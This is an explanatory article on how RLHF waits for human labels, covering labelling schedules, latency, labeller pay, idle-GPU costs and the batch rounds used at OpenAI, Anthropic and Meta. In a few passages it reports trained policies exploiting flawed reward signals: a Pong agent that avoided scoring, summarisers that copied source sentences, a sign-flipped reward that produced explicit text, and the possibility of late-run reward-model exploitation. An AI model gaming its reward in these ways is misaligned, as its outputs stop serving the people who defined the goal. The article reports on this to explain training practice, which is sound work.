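# Waiting for human labels in RLHF: interrupted training, late feedback and ways to keep the model learning

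## How RLHF uses human labels and where it has to wait

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains an AI model on people's judgements of its outputs. Developers use it when they can recognise good behaviour but can't write a rule that measures it, for example, when judging whether a summary is fair, a chatbot's answer helps, or a simulated robot has done a decent backflip. RLHF became widely known through ChatGPT and is now one stage in the training that turns a raw language model into an assistant. Ordinary reinforcement learning needs a reward, a number that measures how well each attempt went. In RLHF that number ultimately comes from people, who read text much more slowly than computers generate it. As a result, hardware or research plans in most RLHF projects end up waiting for someone to choose the better of two answers.

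### The loop

The model being trained is the *policy*, a rule that turns a situation or prompt into an action or answer. *Labellers* judge its outputs, and they may be contractors, crowd workers, experts or ordinary users of a product. They usually give a *comparison*, a label that records which of two or more outputs a person prefers. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Casper, Davies and colleagues, 2023) divides RLHF into collecting feedback, fitting a reward model to it, and optimising the policy against that reward model.

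In an early OpenAI project, *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) collected several summaries of each Reddit post, written by the current policy, the model it started from and the post's own author. Labellers picked the better summary in each pair. The researchers then trained a *reward model* to predict those picks. This model was a copy of the language model with one extra layer on top, and it took a post and a summary and gave a single score. Finally, they trained the policy to write summaries that scored well. Labellers can then compare new summaries from the improved policy, which starts the loop again.

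The policy doesn't train on the raw score alone. Stiennon and colleagues subtracted a penalty:

$$R(x,y) = r(x,y) - \beta \log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_0(y\mid x)}$$

Here $r$ is the reward model's score for summary $y$ of post $x$, $\pi$ is the probability that the current policy writes that summary, $\pi_0$ is the same probability for the starting model, and $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. The penalty keeps the policy close to the kind of text that people have judged, because a reward model is unreliable on text unlike its training data.

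RLHF does not depend on language. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) showed labellers pairs of one- to two-second video clips of simulated robots and Atari games, and asked which clip showed better things happening. Labellers could also call a tie. If they said they couldn't tell, the researchers threw the pair away.

### From clicks to a reward

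A click says which output is better but not by how much. To get a score out of clicks, most RLHF projects use a formula that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. It gives the probability that a person prefers output A to output B:

$$P(A \succ B) = \sigma(r_A - r_B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}$$

Here $\sigma$ is the logistic function, an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a probability. If the reward model scores A at 1.5 and B at 0.5, the difference is 1, and the formula predicts that people will pick A about 73% of the time. A difference of 0 gives 50%, and a difference of 3 gives about 95%. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) points out that only differences matter, so scores of 101.5 and 100.5 would also give 73%, and a score of 0 has no special meaning.

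Fitting the reward model means adjusting it to make the choices people made as probable as possible. The loss for one comparison is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the person's choice. If the labeller picks A in the example, the loss is 0.31. If the labeller picks B, the loss is 1.31, and its gradient with respect to the score difference is also larger in magnitude, 0.73 against 0.27. A choice that the model already rated as likely therefore changes the model little, which matters when trying to ask people fewer questions.

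In practice, projects adjust the formula slightly. Christiano and colleagues assumed a 10% chance that a labeller answers at random, which lowers the 73% to 71% and caps every prediction at 95%, however large the gap in scores. Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, showed labellers four outputs at a time, to spread the effort of reading each prompt over more of them. The probability of choosing one output is then $e^{r}$ for that output divided by the sum of $e^{r}$ over all four.

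### Why there is a reward model in the middle

Christiano and colleagues called it prohibitively expensive to have people score every output directly, without a reward model, when a system needs hundreds or thousands of hours of experience. Their Atari agents trained for 50 million timesteps on 5,500 human labels, or one label for roughly 9,000 timesteps. Ziegler and colleagues trained their language models for 2 million episodes, each a prompt and one output. They used 5,000 labels for tasks about writing style, or one for every 400 episodes, and 60,000 for summarisation, or one for about every 33. The ratios for games and text aren't directly comparable, since an Atari timestep lasts a fraction of a second and an episode is a whole passage of text. The reward model learns from thousands of human answers and then supplies millions of scores, which lets the policy improve on outputs that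 no person ever looks at. Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues (2023), in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, list this use of unlabelled experience among the main benefits of training with a reward model.

Collecting the few thousand labels all at once causes problems because the policy changes during training. A reward model trained on an early policy's outputs later has to score kinds of output that the early policy never produced. *RLHF Deciphered* (2024) notes that the scores become unreliable at the high end in particular, because the early outputs were mostly poor. Christiano and colleagues saw a case of this in the video game Pong. When they used only simulated labels from the start of training, the agent sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score any, and played endless identical volleys.

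How often people need to label new outputs during training seems to depend on the task. For summaries of Reddit posts, Ziegler and colleagues found that labellers preferred a policy trained with fresh labels 64% of the time over one trained with the same number of labels on the starting model's outputs. For the simpler style tasks, the two approaches performed about equally well. The 64% figure should be treated with some caution because training runs vary a lot and few teams can afford to repeat them with real people, but it favours fresh labels, as the Pong result did.

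### Three ways to collect labels, and where each one stops

The answer to "when do people label?" fixes the places where a training run can come to a halt.

- **Offline collection:** sample outputs, *wait for all the labels*, fit the reward model, train the policy to the end.
- **Batched collection:** sample outputs, *wait for this round's labels*, fit the reward model, train the policy with the reward model frozen, then go back to the beginning with the new policy.
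- **Online collection:** *wait for a starting stock of labels*, fit the reward model, then train while people label the current policy's outputs, and *wait again whenever the labels fall too far behind*.

With offline collection, the whole wait for labels comes before training. The policy then trains as fast as the hardware allows. A suitable dataset that someone else has already published removes the wait, but its outputs may look little like the new policy's.

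Batched collection brings back the wait for labels at the end of every round. A laboratory can run another job on its computers in the meantime, but the policy makes no progress until the labels arrive. Ziegler and colleagues recommended batches after trying online collection, where a bug in any one part broke the entire run and bad labels often reached the reward model before anyone had noticed the bad labeller. They argued that with batches, each set of labels can take far longer to come back. Stiennon and colleagues followed that advice a year later. At Anthropic, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022), in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, updated their reward models and policies roughly once a week with new human labels. A weekly schedule also suits commercial labelling vendors, which by Lambert's account deliver comparisons in weekly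 batches, over perhaps six weeks for a smaller contract. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, describes the production pipeline as rarely a single pass, with developers repeatedly updating preference data and reward models.

In online collection, where training stops depends on how tightly the designers tie it to new labels. The system that Ziegler and colleagues built paused before an episode if the number of labels had fallen behind a planned schedule. In *Efficient Exploration at Scale*, Asghari, Chute and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind updated both the reward model and the policy after every 64 choices. Their "labeller" was another reward model, which Google had trained on real human feedback and which replied at machine speed. With human labellers, the same loop would stop after every 64 questions unless someone redesigned it to continue without the answers. The tightest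 coupling would be an update after every comparison. *Online Iterative Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with General Preference Model* (2024) rejects this in favour of large batches, on the grounds that updating a large language model is expensive.

Papers name these schemes inconsistently, so it is safer to classify them by when the labels arrive. Stiennon and colleagues call their alternating rounds "offline", while Bai and colleagues call their weekly rounds "iterated online". Asghari and colleagues use "periodic" for much the same thing, with 25,600 choices per round. In *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2026), "online" covers any scheme that can gather more labels as it goes, including both batched and online collection as defined above.

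### Latency and throughput

How long each stop lasts depends on two quantities that are easy to confuse. *Label latency* is the time from sending a question to a labeller to receiving the answer. *Label throughput* is the number of usable labels that arrive per hour. A thousand labellers who each take home ten comparisons a day and return them the next day have high throughput, at 10,000 labels a day or a little over 400 an hour, but also high latency, at a full day. A colleague who answers in ten seconds but has time for only thirty questions a day has low latency and low throughput. Hiring another thousand people who reply the next day doubles the throughput but doesn't change the latency.

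Which of the two hurts more depends on the number of rounds. If training stops for every round, the total wait is roughly

$$\text{wait} \approx K \times L + \frac{N}{\lambda}$$

for $N$ labels in $K$ rounds, with latency $L$ and throughput $\lambda$. Take 20,000 labels from the thousand overnight labellers. The second term is two days whatever happens. Collecting everything in one round adds one day of latency, for a total of three. Eight rounds take ten days. Rounds of 64 labels, the step size in the DeepMind experiment, would mean 313 rounds and about 315 days, for the same number of labels from the same people. The figures are invented, and real latencies vary from question to question (measured times and costs are a separate matter), but this is the basic reason why a scheme that works beautifully with simulated labellers can be hopeless with human ones.

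A team can avoid this wait by sending new questions before the earlier ones are answered. To receive 10,000 labels a day at a latency of one day, it has to keep about 10,000 questions with labellers at any moment. Ziegler and colleagues did this on a smaller scale, aiming to have at least 1,000 questions outstanding at all times. But the policy may change before a label arrives. A label for an output from an earlier version of the policy is called a *stale label*.

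### Two things that go by the name "asynchronous"

In *asynchronous labelling*, people label while the policy keeps training, and neither side waits for the other. In Christiano and colleagues' 2017 system, clips went from the policy to the labellers, comparisons went from the labellers to the reward model, and updated reward models went back to the policy, all at the same time. Kaufmann and colleagues make it a criterion for inclusion in their survey that feedback must not block the agent and the person need not be there continuously. A more recent example is *Interaction as Intelligence Part II* (2025), in which people follow an AI agent through a long task and step in only when it drifts off course.

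In much recent work on language models, "asynchronous" refers instead to generating outputs on one set of machines while another set updates the policy. *Asynchronous RL* removes a delay that arises when a system alternates strictly between generating and updating. Language models write answers piece by piece, and some answers run far longer than others, so such a system spends a lot of time waiting for the slowest answer in the batch. *Stable Asynchrony* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes asynchronous RL as increasingly central to training language models at scale, and *Asynchronous LLM Post-Training* (2026) also reports growing adoption. There is usually no person in the loop. Huang and colleagues test on mathematics, reasoning and tool use, where a program can often check the result.

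The vocabulary overlaps almost completely, so it is easy to misread a paper's abstract. *Where Does Staleness Accumulate?* (2026) separates the lag that builds up during generation from the lag that builds up during "waiting", which is the time a finished output spends in a pool before the training machine uses it. A paper with "RLHF" in its title may not be about waiting for human labels either. *RLHFless* (2026) is about running RLHF more efficiently on cloud computers, and it takes a trained reward model as given, so the labelling is over before the part it speeds up begins.

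Asynchronous RL can still help a team that depends on labellers, because it shortens the policy training in each round, but not the labelling. If a round consists of two days of labelling and two days of training, halving the training time shortens the round from four days to three. The team then spends two thirds of the round waiting for labels, up from half.

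## What waiting costs in time, money and idle work

The cost of a wait for labels depends on what else goes on during it. In the simplest arrangement the policy trains, stops, and stays stopped while people label. If training takes $T$ hours, the round needs $n$ labels, and usable labels arrive at a throughput of $\lambda$ per hour, the round lasts

$$t_{\text{stop}} = T + \frac{n}{\lambda} + F$$

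Here $F$ stands for the fixed delays, which are about as long for thirty labels as for three thousand: finding and briefing labellers, checking their work, and the latency of the last answer to come back. If people label while the policy trains, and neither side ever runs out of work, the round lasts roughly as long as the slower side:

$$t_{\text{overlap}} \approx \max\left(T,\ \frac{n}{\lambda} + F\right)$$

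Suppose training takes 20 hours, the round needs 3,000 labels at 100 an hour, and the fixed delays come to 10 hours. The labelling side then needs 40 hours. The round takes 60 hours with a stop and 40 with full overlap. The same sums show which improvements are worth paying for:

| Change | Stop for labels | Full overlap |
|---|---|---|
| None | 60 hours | 40 hours |
| Policy trains twice as fast | 50 hours | 40 hours |
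| Fixed delays halve | 55 hours | 35 hours |
| Label throughput doubles | 45 hours | 25 hours |

Faster training doesn't shorten the overlapped round, because training already finishes before labelling. Overlap saves the time taken by the shorter step, here the 20 hours of training, so it can cut a round by at most half. If labelling takes ten times as long as training, overlap saves about 9% of the round.

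The second formula also somewhat overstates the benefit of overlap, because it omits the wait for an initial stock of labels and counts stale labels as fresh. Real systems often overlap labeling and training only partly, with a schedule that determines when the run must pause.

### The 2017 experiments, and a reproduction

Christiano and colleagues published enough figures to fill in the model. Their contractors took 3 to 5 seconds on average to compare a pair of clips, and the experiments with real people needed between 30 minutes and 5 hours of human time. An Atari run took about a day on a machine with one Nvidia K80 GPU, rented for roughly $700 a month. The researchers estimated that the computing cost about $25 and that 5,000 labels, which took 5 hours of work at the US minimum wage, cost about $36.

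Pausing the 24-hour training run for 5 hours of labelling would have stretched it to 29 hours, and the idle time on that machine would have cost only about $5. Christiano and colleagues concluded that further cuts in the number of labels were already bringing diminishing returns, because computing cost about as much as non-expert feedback.

The 5 hours count only the time spent clicking, not elapsed time, so a run that stopped to wait for the contractors would have lost more. Contractors signed up for slots in a spreadsheet and gave feedback at uneven rates. Those who judged Atari games first had to play the game for five minutes, which added a small fixed delay.

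An open-source reproduction of the system came out quite differently. Its programmer trained an agent to stay level with other cars in the driving game Enduro, on an eight-core machine with a graphics chip. The job took about two and a half hours:

- about an hour to collect 500 comparisons of random driving,
- half an hour to pretrain the reward model on them,
- an hour to train the policy, with labelling still going on.

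The programmer named labelling speed as the main bottleneck. Although the system was asynchronous, the policy made no progress for the first hour and a half, since it had no reward model yet. With saved comparisons from an earlier run, the whole job took about half an hour. (That shortcut also reduced the reward model's pretraining from 200 passes over the data to 10, so not all of the two hours saved were labelling time.)

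The two results are compatible because a full Atari run in 2017 needed a day of computing for its 5 hours of labels, while staying level with traffic is simple enough for a policy to learn in an hour.

### Labelling times and prices in 2025 and 2026

Labelling text takes much longer than labelling video clips. Christiano and colleagues found that people needed a while to understand the situation in even a short clip, and that for longer clips the labelling time grew roughly in proportion to length. To compare two long answers, a labeller has to read the question, both answers and sometimes a source document.

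In *Fine-Tuning LLMs with Fine-Grained Human Feedback on Text Spans*, CH-Wang, Svegliato and colleagues (2025) timed four labellers as they compared pairs of long answers to deliberately difficult questions, each about a document such as a news article or a research paper. A plain comparison took 419 seconds on average, about seven minutes. When labellers also marked the passages they liked or disliked and ticked reasons, it took 455 seconds, only 9% more, so most of the effort evidently went into the reading.

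Labelling takes much longer when people also explain their judgements in their own words. For ordinary chat answers, *PERSONAJUDGE* (2026) reports an average of 56 to 57 seconds per judgement, from 21 people who each judged 100 items in each of two datasets. When the same people then explained their reasoning aloud, the total rose to between five and a half and just over six minutes. The difference was larger for code. In a pilot for *Subjective Code Preferences in Experts and Large Language Models* (2026), labellers rated about 90 pairs of programs an hour when they only had to give a number, and the estimate for pairs with a written rationale was 6 an hour.

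Comparisons save time over ratings, though less once you account for needing more of them. In a small study of paintings, *Modeling Art Evaluations from Comparative Judgments* (2026), a comparison took 10.7 seconds and a rating took 27.3, a saving of 60%. But the researchers needed about ten comparisons per painting to match the performance of five ratings, which reduced the saving to 21%.

Questions that need a specialist are among the slowest to label. Each question in *MRMR* (2025), a test of expert-level document search, took 10 minutes to annotate and another 4 to validate. That task differs from comparing answers, but the times give a rough idea of how long expert work takes.

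The last column below puts these times on one scale by showing what each would cost at $15 an hour. That was the median wage among the 160 US data workers who answered the survey for *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, a 2025 study by the campaign group TechEquity and AWU-CWA, a union at Google's parent company.

| What people judged | Time per label | Labels per person-hour | Pay at $15 an hour |
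|---|---|---|---|
| Video clips, 2017 (Christiano and colleagues) | 3–5 s | 720–1,200 | 1–2 cents |
| Paintings (*Modeling Art Evaluations from Comparative Judgments*) | 10.7 s | 336 | 4 cents |
| Code, number only (*Subjective Code Preferences in Experts and Large Language Models*) | 40 s | 90 | 17 cents |
| Chat answers (*PERSONAJUDGE*) | 56–57 s | 63 | 24 cents |
| Chat answers, reasons aloud (*PERSONAJUDGE*) | 333–365 s | 10–11 | $1.39–1.52 |
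| Long answers (CH-Wang and colleagues) | 419 s | 8.6 | $1.75 |
| Code, written rationale (*Subjective Code Preferences in Experts and Large Language Models*) | 10 min | 6 | $2.50 |
| Expert questions, with validation (*MRMR*) | 14 min | 4.3 | $3.50 |

The 5,000 labels that took about 5 hours in 2017 would take 582 hours at the pace of CH-Wang's labellers.

Actual prices fall in the same range. Participants in *Tracing How Annotators Think* (2025) received $3 for a tutorial and ten pairs of fairly short answers, or 30 cents a pair. Three people judged every pair, so the total was about 90 cents a pair. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), which describes a large effort to build reward models, reports a cost of 10 to 70 cents a pair. Annotators in the code study earned about €14 an hour for numbers and €15 for rationales, or roughly €0.16 and €2.50 a pair.

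Specialists in mathematics can cost several times more per hour. Outlier, a labelling platform owned by Scale AI, advertised a rate of $50 an hour to one student, according to circe in *Training large language models on my loved ones' data*. Half the assigned tasks were reviews of other people's questions, which paid $25, and a question that the model solved too quickly earned nothing. These figures come from one person's experience and show what workers receive, which is less than laboratories pay the platform.

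Time per label is also a poor guide to how fast labels arrive. The Skywork team had fewer than 20 annotators, including some authors who volunteered, and produced 2,000 to 3,000 labels a week for about nine months. No pair took longer than five minutes, so 3,000 labels took at most 250 hours, or about 13 hours a week each for a team of nearly 20. Assuming 40 hours of labelling a week per annotator would have overestimated the throughput about threefold.

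The fixed delays can outweigh all of this. Lambert writes that new customers may struggle to get data quickly because vendors favour large accounts and famous names, and that buyers have to book labellers for mathematics or code weeks ahead. In Lambert's example of a six-week contract for about $500,000, the first weeks go largely on calibration, and the buyer should expect to discard more of the early batches than of the later ones. The team hopes to see the data improve the model by the fourth or fifth week. In the timing model, $F$ is then several weeks and $\lambda$ starts low, so hiring faster readers would barely change the finishing date.

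### What idle machines cost

Collecting 10,000 comparisons of answers as long as those in CH-Wang's study would take 1,164 hours of work. Forty labellers working 29 paid hours a week, the median in the AWU-CWA survey, would finish in about a week. Their pay at $15 an hour would total about $17,500, before the vendor's margin. With two days of policy training and one day of checking, the round would last ten days if training stops while labels are collected, or eight if training and labelling fully overlap.

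In the version that stops, the machines have nothing to do for eight days out of ten. If the team rents $G$ graphics processing units (GPUs, the chips that train most AI models) at a price $p$ per hour, a wait of $W$ hours costs

$$C = G \times p \times W \times (1-u)$$

where $u$ is the share of the wait that the machines spend on other useful work. The cloud company Nebius raised its on-demand price for an Nvidia H100, a widely used GPU, from $3.85 to $4.50 an hour on 1 October 2026, according to Asianet Newsable's *NBIS Stock Rallies As Neocloud Operator Hikes Prices*. For 64 of them, eight days with $u = 0$ cost about $55,000, more than three times the labellers' pay. The two bills are equal at around 20 GPUs. On Nvidia's newer B300, at $9.50 an hour, the wait would cost about $117,000.

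These are one company's list prices. SemiAnalysis, a firm that tracks the chip industry, reports a market average of $2.80 for an H100 in March 2026 in its *GPU Spot-Contract Composite Index methodology*, which would lower the $55,000 to about $34,000. Even so, the cost of idle machines relative to human labor has risen a good deal since 2017, when the idle time cost $5.

Overlap alone doesn't remove the cost. In the eight-day round the machines still train for only two days, and the other six cost about $41,000 at Nebius's price unless the policy carries on training against an ageing reward model. It is usually cheaper to raise $u$ by giving the machines another job. A large laboratory can use them for a different training run, tests of a finished model, or answering users. Hardware evidently moves between training and answering users. In December 2026, Elon Musk was looking to rent machines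 to run the chatbot Grok so that the part of the Colossus 2 cluster not already rented out could concentrate on training, according to IBTimes UK's *'Actually Online Right Now'*.

A company can also rent out its idle machines. The Information's *Some AI Developers Are Renting Out Servers They Don’t Need* drew on brokers who arrange such deals, and World Journal's *AI開發商後悔租借太多算力 開始轉售彌補損失* reported that one broker had expected AI companies to rent out their clusters between training runs. Handing rented machines back is riskier, because a team that gives up a big cluster for a week might not get it back. SemiAnalysis listed on-demand H100s as sold out from February to April 2026, and its article *The Great GPU Shortage* described how hard it was to rent a cluster. By November contract prices for B300s had fallen 10% in a month, but Musk said that large, well-connected blocks were still getting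 more expensive. It may therefore make sense for a team to pay for some idle time.

Running other jobs during the wait only helps if the gap is long enough. A week between rounds is ample. But with an update after every 64 choices, as in the online loop of Asghari and colleagues, forty people reading long answers would take about 14 minutes over each set, which is hardly enough time to stop a large job, run another and restart the first. Long gaps can be hard to schedule. Lambert notes that laboratories plan the heavy jobs on their clusters weeks or months ahead, so if a batch of labels arrives late, the machines may already be assigned to another project. A team with one server and one project has no other job to run.

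None of this makes the policy ready any sooner. With $u = 1$, the wait has no hardware cost, but the round still takes ten days.

### Labellers wait too

The same ten-day round leaves the forty labellers without questions while the policy trains, unless the vendor has another customer for them. Labellers can also run out of work in an asynchronous system, because a person giving a thousand answers an hour can, for a while, judge clips faster than the system supplies them. Christiano and colleagues told their contractors that if the server had no more clips to show, they should wait a minute, refresh the page, and message one of the researchers if nothing appeared for more than a couple of minutes.

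For many data workers such gaps are much longer. In AWU-CWA and TechEquity's survey, 85% said their employers expected them to be on call when there were no tasks. Two thirds spent at least three hours a week at their computers waiting for tasks, and 26% spent more than eight. Only 30% said they were paid for this time. Someone who earns $15 an hour for 29 paid hours and waits another eight without pay averages $11.76 an hour over all 37 hours. One worker on Amazon's task marketplace, Mechanical Turk, described leaving the computer on overnight and starting at 3 a.m. when well-paid jobs appeared.

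The survey's respondents were recruited through social media and worker networks, which may have favoured people with complaints, and their work included search rating and content moderation as well as RLHF. We can't tell from the survey how much of the waiting came from paused training runs, but it does show that one project can be short of labels while labellers have nothing to do.

Some of this waiting is the price of quick answers. If questions arrive at random, and each takes a labeller $s$ minutes on average, a standard result in queueing theory gives the average latency as

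$$L = \frac{s}{1-\rho}$$

where $\rho$ is the share of time that the labeller is busy. (The formula is for a single labeller whose answering times vary at random; a large pool does better, but the pattern is the same.) For a seven-minute comparison, a labeller who is busy half the time returns an answer in 14 minutes on average. One who is busy 90% of the time takes 70 minutes, nearly all of it spent on questions already in the queue. Low latency requires people with time to spare, and a crowd service that promises answers in seconds has to keep some of them waiting on purpose.

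Another way to raise throughput is to hurry people. In the survey, more than two thirds of respondents had to meet average times for their tasks, and over half of those said the times were often too short for accurate work. A former Outlier worker described projects that allowed five minutes to read an essay-length text, grade it and write feedback, while CH-Wang's labellers took seven minutes to compare two long answers. A third of the workers skipped tasks or passed them on every week because of the limits. Those tasks go back into the queue, and rushed answers may fail their checks, so usable labels can arrive more slowly than expected from the time limits.

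A team can also pay labellers to stand by. Leaving 64 H100s idle for an hour costs $288 at Nebius's price, as much as paying 19 labellers the median wage for that hour. If the machines have no other work, keeping a dozen people on standby for the hour is cheaper than letting the cluster stop. But an employer that doesn't pay for waiting time has labellers on standby for free, so it has little reason to send them questions at a steadier rate.

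## Schedules that tie training to the supply of labels

A team that labels during training has to decide how much the policy may train before more labels arrive. The early RLHF projects used a formula to set how many labels people should have given by each point in the run. Most later developers have worked in rounds, and the length of a round depends as much on when a vendor delivers the labels as on how long the computation takes.

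### A labelling rate that falls during training

Christiano and colleagues asked for labels fastest at the start. In their robotics experiments, a quarter of all the comparisons came before training and showed an untrained policy moving at random. After $T$ frames of training, the labelling rate, as a fraction of its starting value, was

$$\frac{2{,}000{,}000}{T + 2{,}000{,}000}$$

The rate falls to half its initial value after 2 million frames, a quarter after 6 million and a tenth after 18 million. The number of labels collected during the first $T$ frames of training is therefore proportional to $\ln(1 + T/2{,}000{,}000)$, so the same number arrives each time $T + 2{,}000{,}000$ doubles. For example, if a run with 700 labels, as in the robotics experiments, lasted 14 million frames (a length chosen to keep the arithmetic simple), 175 labels would come before training, 175 in the first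 2 million frames, 175 in the next 4 million and 175 in the last 8 million.

For Atari games, the researchers collected 500 of the 5,500 labels before training. They then lowered the labeling rate every 5 million frames, roughly in proportion to $5{,}000{,}000/(T + 5{,}000{,}000)$.

Christiano and colleagues called this *label annealing*. Early labels matter most because the policy starts learning from the reward model straight away and may never unlearn what a bad one teaches it. Once the policy stops trying a useful move, it also stops producing clips of that move for people to judge. In the Atari games, they also guarded against this by training the reward model for 200 passes over the first labels before the policy started to learn. But they couldn't collect all the labels at the start, because the policy reaches new situations as it improves. The Atari reward model trained on only the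 latest 3,000 labels, so by the end of a 5,500-label run it had dropped the first 2,500, including all those from the untrained policy.

A program that simulates a labeller can follow such a schedule exactly, but the human contractors followed it only approximately because they gave feedback at uneven rates. They could start up to 10 minutes before or after their booked time for the robotics tasks, and up to 30 minutes for Atari. The policy kept training when a contractor was late. At 3 to 5 seconds a comparison, 700 robotics labels take 35 to 58 minutes, so starting 10 minutes late could shift a good part of the schedule.

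### A rule for stopping the run

Ziegler and colleagues built a stricter system. Before episode $n$, it needed

$$l(n) = N_0 + (N - N_0)\left(1 - \left(1 - \frac{n}{M}\right)^2\right)$$

labels, where $N_0$ is the starting stock, $N$ is the total for the whole run and $M$ is the number of episodes, 2 million. If fewer than $l(n)$ had arrived, training paused until they did. The largest summarisation runs used 60,000 labels. With a starting stock of 10,000, an illustrative figure, the rule gives this timetable:

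| Episodes completed | Labels due | New labels since the previous row |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10,000 | – |
| 500,000 | 31,875 | 21,875 |
| 1,000,000 | 47,500 | 15,625 |
| 1,500,000 | 56,875 | 9,375 |
| 2,000,000 | 60,000 | 3,125 |

Training requires one new label for every 20 episodes at the start, one for every 40 at the halfway point and almost none at the end. Labellers work at a more even pace. At a steady 500 labels an hour, the starting stock takes 20 hours, the labels for the first million episodes take 75, and those for the second million take 25. If the hardware can run a million episodes in 50 hours, training would repeatedly stop to wait for labels in the first half of the run, adding 25 hours, and would never stop in the second. To avoid the stops, a team needs more labellers in the first few days than it can use later.

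The system sent out another batch whenever the total sent fell below $l(n) + 1{,}000$, to keep at least 1,000 questions with the labellers. At 500 labels an hour, 1,000 questions are two hours' work, so answers have to come back within about two hours on average or the supply slows down. The same rule stops labels from running much more than 1,000 ahead of the schedule. The example policy would use up a surplus of 1,000 labels in about an hour at the start of the run and two hours at the halfway point, so a run like this needs people labelling around the clock.

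Ziegler and colleagues refitted the reward model 19 times during training, each time from scratch on all the labels so far. They spaced the refits evenly by number of labels, so the number of episodes between refits varied widely. In the example, refitting every 2,500 labels would put the first refit after about 51,000 episodes and the last about 447,000 episodes before the end. The reward model would therefore stay fixed for more than the last fifth of the run. This is reasonable if the policy changes most at the beginning, but if it started exploiting the reward model in a new way late in the run, no refit would correct it.

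### The case for batches

Ziegler and colleagues came to prefer batches because of three problems with their online system.

- **Software complexity:** collecting labels, fitting the reward model and training the policy all ran inside one distributed system, which slowed development.
- **Hard debugging:** to find a fault, the researchers often had to run one part separately offline, fix it, and go back to the online system until the next fault.
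- **Late quality checks:** Scale AI, the labelling company, often identified bad labellers too late to keep their answers out of the reward model.

The most visible damage was to quality control. Scale had a few trusted labellers answer a large set of questions, then hid the ones they agreed on in the freelancers' work as tests. The test questions all used outputs from the starting model, so as the policy changed, its outputs looked less like the tests, and freelancers could in principle tell them apart. The researchers often learned that quality had slipped only after a training run had finished.

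Meanwhile, the labellers had been rewarding summaries that copied the original, perhaps because copying is quick to check. The policies trained on 60,000 labels copied whole sentences 71% of the time for Reddit posts and 98% of the time for news articles. Ziegler and colleagues blamed online collection for their failure to catch this, but it may not be entirely to blame, since the instructions never told labellers to penalise copying. The team's offline labels came through the same fast-turnaround process, so the experiments can't separate the effect of labelling during training from that of hurried checking.

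With batches, engineers can test each part separately, and the labelling company has days to check a batch before anyone uses it. Refitting the reward model from scratch on all the labels so far still takes little compute, because there are relatively few human labels. Ziegler and colleagues also cited earlier research on dialogue systems, in which online and batched training performed about equally well in simulation. Their argument for batches was mostly about engineering and label quality, not about whether fresher labels give a better policy.

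One disadvantage of collecting labels in batches is that labellers may not see the new policy's outputs until the training phase is over, when it is too late to stop a faulty run. In one of Ziegler and colleagues' runs, a bug reversed the sign of the reward while the researchers were asleep. By the time they noticed, the policy had learned to write sexually explicit text, which the instructions told labellers to rate very low. The team suggested letting any labeller halt a run, much as workers in Toyota's factories can pull a cord to stop the production line.

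### Rounds at OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta

Working in batches, Stiennon and colleagues trained each new reward model on all the labels collected so far, and their records show how irregular the rounds were:

| Reward model | Total labels | New labels |
|---|---|---|
| First | 10,790 | 10,790 |
| Second | 41,914 | 31,124 |
| Third | 47,145 | 5,231 |
| Fourth | 64,709 | 17,564 |

The researchers had no systematic plan for which policies to sample from and chose what seemed best at the time. Fewer than a quarter of the final labels involved a summary from a policy trained by reinforcement learning. Most labels compared summaries written by people or by models trained only to imitate human-written summaries.

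Label quality was much better than in the 2019 project. Labellers agreed with the researchers 77% of the time, and the researchers agreed with each other 73% of the time. The improvement can't all be attributed to batches, because the team also gave labellers detailed instructions, regular feedback and a shared chat room, and asked them to choose between two summaries instead of four. Labellers' standards may also drift over many rounds. To detect this, the team included comparisons between a baseline model's summaries and human-written ones in most batches. The preference between the two stayed roughly constant.

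Bai and colleagues began collecting labels and retraining in weekly rounds only at the end of their project. They first collected 86,000 comparisons with a model that had not been through RLHF, then 54,000 with a system that generated several answers and used an early reward model to pick the best. The weekly phase lasted about five weeks and added 22,000 comparisons, or about 4,400 a week. In each round they mixed the new labels with the old ones, fitted new reward models and trained a new policy instead of continuing with the previous one. They also gave labellers several versions of the policy at once, because RLHF tends to make a single policy's answers less varied. They used the wait for weekly labels to run most of their other experiments on the data they already had.

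Meta collected far more labels for its Llama 2 chat models. *Llama 2* (2023) reports about 1.4 million comparisons in 14 weekly batches, which grew from 5,561 comparisons in the first week to 249,356 in the last. Meta added labellers over time, and they got faster with practice. It trained five successive versions of the policy, with an average of nearly three weekly batches per version. Before each new version, the team collected comparisons of the latest model's answers.

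This is almost the reverse of the schedules from 2017 and 2019. In the pause-rule example above, 79% of the labels are due by the halfway point, whereas Meta had received 20% of its labels halfway through its 14 weeks. While it waited for its own labels, Meta started training its reward models on public datasets. A slow start is also less risky when a project works in rounds. Christiano and colleagues worried that a single continuous run could go wrong early and never recover, but a team that trains a new policy in each round, as Anthropic did, can discard a policy that goes wrong.

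Training in rounds can cause a different kind of forgetting. Up to the third version, Meta trained each policy only on the best answers from the version before it, and the third was worse at writing rhyming poems. The team then added the best answers from all earlier versions to the training data, which helped considerably.

Later rounds are also harder to label. In Meta's later batches, labellers increasingly rated one answer only negligibly better than the other, or said they were unsure, because both were good. On the helpfulness test, the reward model agreed with labellers 81% of the time when they found one answer significantly better, and 55% of the time when they could hardly tell which was better. At Anthropic, the final reward model was right on 74% of comparisons from the first phase of the project and 67% of those from the weekly phase. The model may therefore learn less from a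 hundred thousand labels in the last round than from the same number in an early one.

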